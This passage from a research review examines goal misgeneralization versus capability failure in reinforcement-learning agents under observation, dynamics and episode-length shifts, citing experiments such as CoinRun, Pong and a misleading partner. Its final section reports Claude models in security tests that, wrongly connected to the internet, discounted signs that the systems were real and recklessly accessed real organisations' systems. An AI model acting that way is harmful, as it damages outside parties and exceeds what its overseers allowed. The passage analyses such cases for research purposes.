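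Langosco and colleagues report consistent behaviour across several seeds in each of their experiments, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same when they repeated the yellow-line experiment in the original maze. The main result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Comparisons between kinds of shift need more caution, because with only a few agents in each group, random variation between seeds could produce a difference on its own.

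### Contrast, lighting and backgrounds

Some visual changes leave the agent unable to do much at all. In slides for the machine learning conference ICML, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this capability failure with CoinRun images whose contrast they changed. The change corrupts the agent's observations but doesn't move the coin or the obstacles. The slides don't give a failure rate.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of similar changes in another platform game. The agent has to run right, earns reward for new progress, and succeeds if it gets nearly to the end of the course. The researchers changed one visual feature at a time and kept the rewards and physics the same. They used 34 pairs of training and test settings, with ten agents per pair.

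| What changed | Success rate in training setting | Success rate in test setting | Reduction in distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Distracting figures | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 31% |
| Colour of the course | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Lighting | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters, including contrast | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

Changing the contrast alone reduced the success rate by 91.5%. The researchers recorded each agent's best result at any point in training, so a typical agent probably did worse at the end of training than the table shows.

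The background had no association with the goal in training and was often plain black throughout, so it couldn't indicate where to go or what to do. The failures look like capability failures. The agents still covered most of the distance, but they lost the ability to finish. Because the game rewards moving right, the distance they covered doesn't show that they were competently pursuing a proxy such as "move right" instead of the goal. A policy that ignores the screen and always presses "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time, far more often than the trained agents did with altered filters.

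Training on more varied backgrounds made agents much less sensitive to background changes, even though no background had ever been a proxy for the goal. Agents trained on a black background lost 92% of their success rate on a purple one, while those trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on purple, lime and indigo ones. Agents trained with three background pictures did as well with a fourth as with the original three.

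The effect of distracting figures depended on what they looked like. Adding seven shapes identical to the agent reduced success by 92%, perhaps because the network could no longer distinguish the agent from the other shapes. But resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since success fell only 1.4% when the agent was drawn as a skeleton and other skeletons appeared. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar game, with moving distractors that resemble the agent and backgrounds drawn independently of the game's state.

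Cherepanov and colleagues also prove that, after a visual change, a policy that sees only the current image behaves exactly like some other policy in the unchanged game. That other policy might be incompetent or might be good at pursuing something else, and a drop in reward alone isn't enough to tell which. To separate the two cases in their mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured return on the proxy, which they never used in training. Few experiments on backgrounds measure proxy return, often because there is no obvious proxy.

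### Backgrounds that track progress

A background can also be closely associated with success in training. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that earned reward for moving right in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. As Sonic moves forward, the clouds move backward and the timer runs. The levels are much the same each time, so the timer can indicate what is coming next.

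Maps of which pixels most affected the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and background objects. An agent trained with only the scoreboard visible still reached the target reward on the 47 training levels. When the scoreboard was covered during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

The timer was irrelevant to the task but correlated with progress, and the failure still looks like a capability failure. The timer can prompt the agent to jump at a certain moment, but the agent can't go to it. On a new level the prompt comes at the wrong moment, and the agent jumps badly. The experiment measured only reward, so it provides no evidence that the agent was competently pursuing another goal.

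Song and colleagues used a simple model to show how this dependence arises. The agent's observation has two parts, f(s) and g_θ(s). Both are computed from the true state s, but f is the same in every level, while g_θ changes with the level θ. Suppose the best action is Ps, where P is a fixed matrix. In a single training level, the agent can recover s from either part, so it can give weight α to the first and 1 − α to the second:

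αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps.

Every α gives the right action in training. In a new level, the second part no longer relates to s as it did in training, so the action becomes αPs plus something close to noise. With α = 0.5, the agent responds to the true state only half as strongly as it should, and the noise adds further error. In a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network, provably can't remove the unwanted part.

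Larger networks often did better in these experiments. When the researchers gave networks only g_θ, so that memorising levels was the only way to succeed, one common network could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A deeper network with more parameters couldn't memorise even two. The deeper network also generalised better when it received both parts, which suggests its architecture made it less likely to rely on level-specific features.

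Pong gives a more concrete example of a misleading cue. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so during training the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that agents learn to use the paddle to locate the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes an agent that thoroughly beat its opponent in the ordinary game but couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden, which is a capability failure.

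Blüml and colleagues changed colours or rules in many other Atari games and compared agents with people. People mostly kept or improved their scores on the 15 modified games they played, while the agents' scores usually fell sharply. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned policies misaligned with the task. The human scores are good evidence that the modified games weren't harder, but an agent can fail even an easier game because it has lost a skill, not because it is pursuing another goal. Colour changes barely affected agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, which is expected if the list stays the same.

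### Cues that select a behaviour

An agent can make more coherent mistakes when it uses a correlated cue to choose among several learned behaviours. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a robot that learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrations used two methods equally often, but the horizontal pulls were usually shown against a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, which made the top book fall. The robot succeeded 44% of the time.

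Success rose to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations that caused the problem and rebalanced the data. The robot had still targeted the right book but competently used the wrong method, so this is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization or a simple loss of skill. Because the robot learned by imitation rather than from reward, the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

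*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a failure closer to pursuit of a wrong goal. It finds that robots that follow written instructions can confuse the task they were given with another task that was associated with the camera view in training. If the robot then carries out the other task competently, the view has acted as a proxy for the instruction.

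A study of language models provides a cleaner test with reinforcement learning, although the cue is text, not an image. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, which benefit from running code. They added an irrelevant tag to all the factual questions. They then added the same tag to mathematics questions and measured how often the models searched the web.

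A tag that resembled a web index reference raised the search rate on one set of school mathematics problems from 0.9% to 40.1%. The model had learned to search well but did so where it wasn't needed. Attaching code-like tags to the mathematics questions had no comparable effect on factual ones. The model had improved on factual questions during training but had made little progress on mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only once the model has learned to use the tool reliably. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags attached to factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

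Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the reward. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so a model could search needlessly, ignore the result and still earn the reward. Accuracy on the school problems was 83.0% with the web index tag and 84.4% without it, so most of these searches reduced the training reward little or not at all. They are mistakes if the designer also wants the model to avoid needless searches. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the model almost completely stopped searching on mathematics questions, with or without the tag.

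## Experiments and incidents in which actions have new consequences

After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun, their agents kept running to the right-hand end of the level. The agents might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Researchers could distinguish these two proxies by changing what happens at the wall, but not by moving the coin, because both proxies favour the same run wherever the coin is.

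### The permeable wall

In a further test, the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall. This is a dynamics shift, because moving right while touching the wall now has a different result. The table shows where each objective leads.

| Objective | In training | Coin moved | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | right-hand end | wherever the coin is | wherever the coin is |
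| Move right | right-hand end | right-hand end | through the wall and onward |
| Reach the wall | right-hand end | right-hand end | stop at the wall, or come back to it |

The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

In a typical episode, the critic's estimate of future reward peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned "move right" while the critic had learned "move to the wall". They add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if a critic had learned the true value of every state.

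The training setup may explain the mismatch. PPO uses the critic only during training, when reaching the coin ended the episode, so the policy never had to learn what to do afterward. A policy that pursued the wall could also have kept pressing "right" without moving past it, because the wall was solid. Some of the 114 crossings might therefore come from a habit that was consistent with the "reach the wall" proxy during training. The agent's failure to turn back counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the agent was then in a part of the level it had never seen.

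The permeable wall separates two proxies from each other, not the intended goal from a proxy that had matched it until then. Which proxy the agent learned still matters, because if the ground beyond the wall were dangerous, an agent that moves right would walk into it and an agent that stops at the wall would not. A test that only moves the coin would not reveal this difference.

### A guide that misleads

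The behaviour of other characters is also part of the dynamics, although one can also describe it as a hidden part of the start state. Shah and colleagues changed this behaviour by giving their agent a partner that visited the coloured spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed the partner despite the penalties.

This failure has been described as found "in the wild" because the agent came from earlier research on learning by watching others and nobody had designed it to fail. In training, a partner that knew the correct order was present in some episodes and could disappear partway through. The agent was rewarded only for its own visits, not for following, although one part of its training required it to predict the partner's position. It learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone after the partner left.

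These disappearances had already ruled out the simplest version of the proxy, which was to stay close to the partner. An agent that did only that would have had nothing to do once the partner was gone, and would have lost reward. An agent that followed its partner when there was one, and otherwise repeated the partner's route, would not have had this problem, because every training partner knew the way.

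In the tests, the agent had to visit five locations in order. Shah and colleagues ran 100 random seeds with each of three partners: one that knew the order, one that acted randomly, and one that always went to an incorrect next location. With the third partner, the agent scored far below a random policy. The researchers also stopped partners from disappearing during the tests, so the tests differed from training in two ways. Keeping the partner present shouldn't affect the comparison between partners, but it meant the agent was never left alone to explore after following a bad one.

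The agent was clearly competent at something, but it is harder to tell whether it was capable of the *intended* task, as Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization. Some training episodes had no partner, so the agent had presumably practised finding the order for itself. But training never required the separate skill of noticing that a guide is wrong. Under their provisional definition, one could test for this capability by training the agent briefly with bad partners. If it quickly learned to ignore them, it was already capable of doing so. The researchers who built the agent suggested a similar remedy, training with a wider range of partners.

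Despite that doubt, this is the clearest case among the experiments described here of goal misgeneralization under a dynamics shift, because the agent's behaviour stayed coherent enough to predict where it would go next.

### An opponent that stops moving

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered that Pong agents rely on the opponent's paddle. They did so by building agents whose decisions people can read as a decision tree. One tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable cue.

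Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice, had not revealed this. For ordinary deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that understood the game. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), however, had found that an agent that beat the same computer-controlled opponent over 95% of the time attended to little except its own paddle as the ball approached. The paper concluded that the agent had overfitted to that opponent, whose movements are fully predictable.

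Two kinds of shift break the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle. Hiding the opponent while it continues to play is an observation shift, and it reduced agents to the level of random play. Making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball is a dynamics shift, and it removes the cue just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent against the opponent that stands still. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and five of the six went from winning to losing heavily. For example, the score of an agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, fell from 19 to −15. The exception was IMPALA, which has a more complex network than most of the others. Its score fell only from 9 to 6, so an agent can learn to play Pong without relying on the opponent's paddle.

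Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment. The proxy would be something like "keep your paddle level with the opponent's". When the opponent is hidden, the agent can't see what it is supposed to line up with, so a failure can't show whether it was pursuing this proxy. When the opponent stands still, an agent pursuing the proxy should hold its paddle level with the opponent's while the ball goes past. A score of −15 fits this behaviour but also fits aimless movement, so the distance between the two paddles would be more informative.

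Even perfect alignment with the other paddle would be weak evidence of a goal. "Move towards the height of the other paddle" is a simple rule that maps an input directly to an action, so in the terms of *Agents and Devices* the agent would be about as borderline a case as a thermostat. It seems more natural to say that the agent had a poor way of locating the ball.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another way to distinguish the two failures, using a thought experiment about an agent that plans with a model of how its environment changes. A more accurate model should reduce capability failures, but it could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In Pong, predicting the ball's path better would help the agent return it. In the world of coloured spheres, predicting the partner's path better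 would help the agent follow a bad partner into more penalties. The agents in these experiments don't necessarily plan this way, but the thought experiment agrees with the evidence above that the failure in Pong is probably a capability failure and that following the bad partner is probably goal misgeneralization.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents without giving them the opponent's position. These agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with a hidden opponent by returning steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. So the ball alone provides enough information to play well, and hiding the opponent did not make the game impossible for the agents that failed.

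A third Atari result resembles these but has a different cause. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is meant to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points in total, and agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the score of an agent trained with PPO fell from about 13,500 to 0, and none of the other five kinds of agent scored above 81. The agents could now reach the joey safely and still earn points for it. They had learned to prefer punching from the game's own reward, so the cause was a badly specified reward, not goal misgeneralization. Without monkeys, the agents also had nothing to punch, like the mouse that had learned to look for something yellow and was put in a maze with nothing yellow in it.

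### Episodes that last longer

A goal and its proxy can also decouple when the start states, dynamics, observations and irrelevant features all stay the same. Shah and colleagues showed this with a game on a 14 by 14 grid, which begins with five monsters, five shields and five apples. Collecting an apple earns 1 point. Colliding with a monster loses the agent 1 point unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Shields earn no points themselves. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters, and on apples once the monsters are gone.

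The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them on episodes of 200 steps. For each training length, they trained ten agents, discarded the best and worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

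Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so "collect shields and apples" and "collect apples and avoid monsters" lead to much the same behaviour in a short episode. Later on, the agent has often destroyed every monster, and shields become worthless. If the last monster disappears at step 40, a preference for shields is a mistake for the last 160 steps of a 200-step episode, whereas a 25-step episode ends before the preference becomes a mistake.

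None of the four kinds of shift describes this well. The longer episode begins in the same states and follows the same rules, but occupancy changes. The agent's own success takes it into states without monsters, which it rarely met in training and where it now spends most of its time. If the number of steps remaining counts as part of the state, this is formally a start-state shift, since no training episode began with 200 steps to go, but that label hides the change in occupancy that caused the failure. Starting some short episodes without monsters would probably have helped as much as making the episodes longer.

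Agents trained on 25 steps failed only partially. They still collected apples, and their behaviour fell somewhere between the intended behaviour and an unconditional preference for shields. They were clearly competent, so this isn't a capability failure. However, some of the extra shields may reflect a wrong belief about the game rather than a wrong goal, because hoarding shields makes sense for an agent that expects more monsters, and short episodes offer little evidence that no more will come.

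A related game from the same paper has no episodes. An agent earns a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees appear more often when more are standing. With nine trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is about 29%. With one left it is about 9%, and with none it is one in a million. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement raised its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" favoured the same changes. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent never recovered.

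Here the agent caused the shift by getting better at its task. Fixed test levels would be a poor way to find this kind of failure, because the agent must be competent enough to produce the situation in which goal and proxy differ.

### Why there are so few experiments

Of the three examples, the wall, the guide and the opponent, only the guide shows fairly clearly that a change in dynamics separated an intended goal from a proxy. One reason the evidence is so limited is that few test environments vary dynamics alone. In Kirk and colleagues' catalogue, nine environments vary only the state and ten vary only observations, but just one, a suite of robot-control tasks called RWRL, varies only dynamics. In the others, a researcher who wants to study dynamics has to hold everything else fixed, which isn't always possible. Kirk and colleagues name only one environment, CausalWorld, that makes it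 easy to test every kind of variation.

The survey behind these counts doesn't cover research with several learning agents, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat the other agents as part of the dynamics. The counts may therefore underestimate how common experiments with unfamiliar partners and opponents are.

Newer research has produced more environments with changed dynamics, but not more proxies to go with them. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) hold the reward fixed and vary only how the environment responds to actions. Their method uses the context to generate some of the policy's weights, and it generalised better than adding the context to the policy's input. Benad and colleagues built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, in which controls may be reversed or swapped and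 bodies may differ in features such as mass or leg length. On contexts held out from training, their agents outperformed agents given ordinary training on varied contexts by 58% on average.

Both papers measure return on the intended task, which suits their purpose but can't identify goal misgeneralization. Many of the tasks also leave little room for it. For example, an agent balancing a pole has only one thing to do. A task in which an arm has to touch a target would be more promising. Researchers could add a second object that always sat beside the target in training, then change the arm's controls or length so that one object became harder to reach than the other.

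Applying each kind of shift in turn to the same trained agents, with the same goal and proxy throughout, would be more informative still. Some existing results partly do this. Shah and colleagues tested the same agent with a flipped view and with a misleading guide. The two Pong variations break the same cue in different ways. Blüml and colleagues also tested several kinds of change within other games, and the scores below are for two of their six kinds of agent.

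| Game | Change | Kind of shift | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | none | – | 99 | 94 |
| Boxing | player coloured red | observation | −1 | −3 |
| Boxing | players' positions switched | start state | 57 | 94 |
| Freeway | none | – | 31 | 33 |
| Freeway | all cars black | observation | 25 | 28 |
| Freeway | all cars stopped | dynamics | 8 | 35 |

In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. Stopping the traffic hurt the PPO agent much more than repainting the cars did, even though it should make crossing trivial. The IMPALA agent did worse with repainted cars than with stopped ones, and its score rose slightly when the cars stopped. In Boxing, a change of colour ruined both agents' performance, while switching positions made no difference to IMPALA. The harm from each kind of shift evidently depends on the agent and the game, so a ranking based on one agent would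 be unreliable. There is also no proxy to compare with these scores.

### A simulation that was not sealed

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. This can be read as a dynamics shift, because actions that would have affected only a simulation now affected outsiders. In a sealed simulation, "complete the exercise" and "complete the exercise without harming anyone" favour the same behaviour, and the internet connection decoupled them. But one could equally say that the rules stayed the same and a hidden fact about the starting situation changed, namely whether the systems within reach were real.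 The instructions were wrong about that fact, so missing information could explain part of the behaviour. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. There is also no identified training reward and proxy to compare, and the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests. In the first three cases, disclosed in July, only the most recent model recognised that a target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions and said the incidents were not a controlled comparison, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. The incidents are therefore better evidence that such shifts happen in practice than of which kind separates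 a goal from its proxy.
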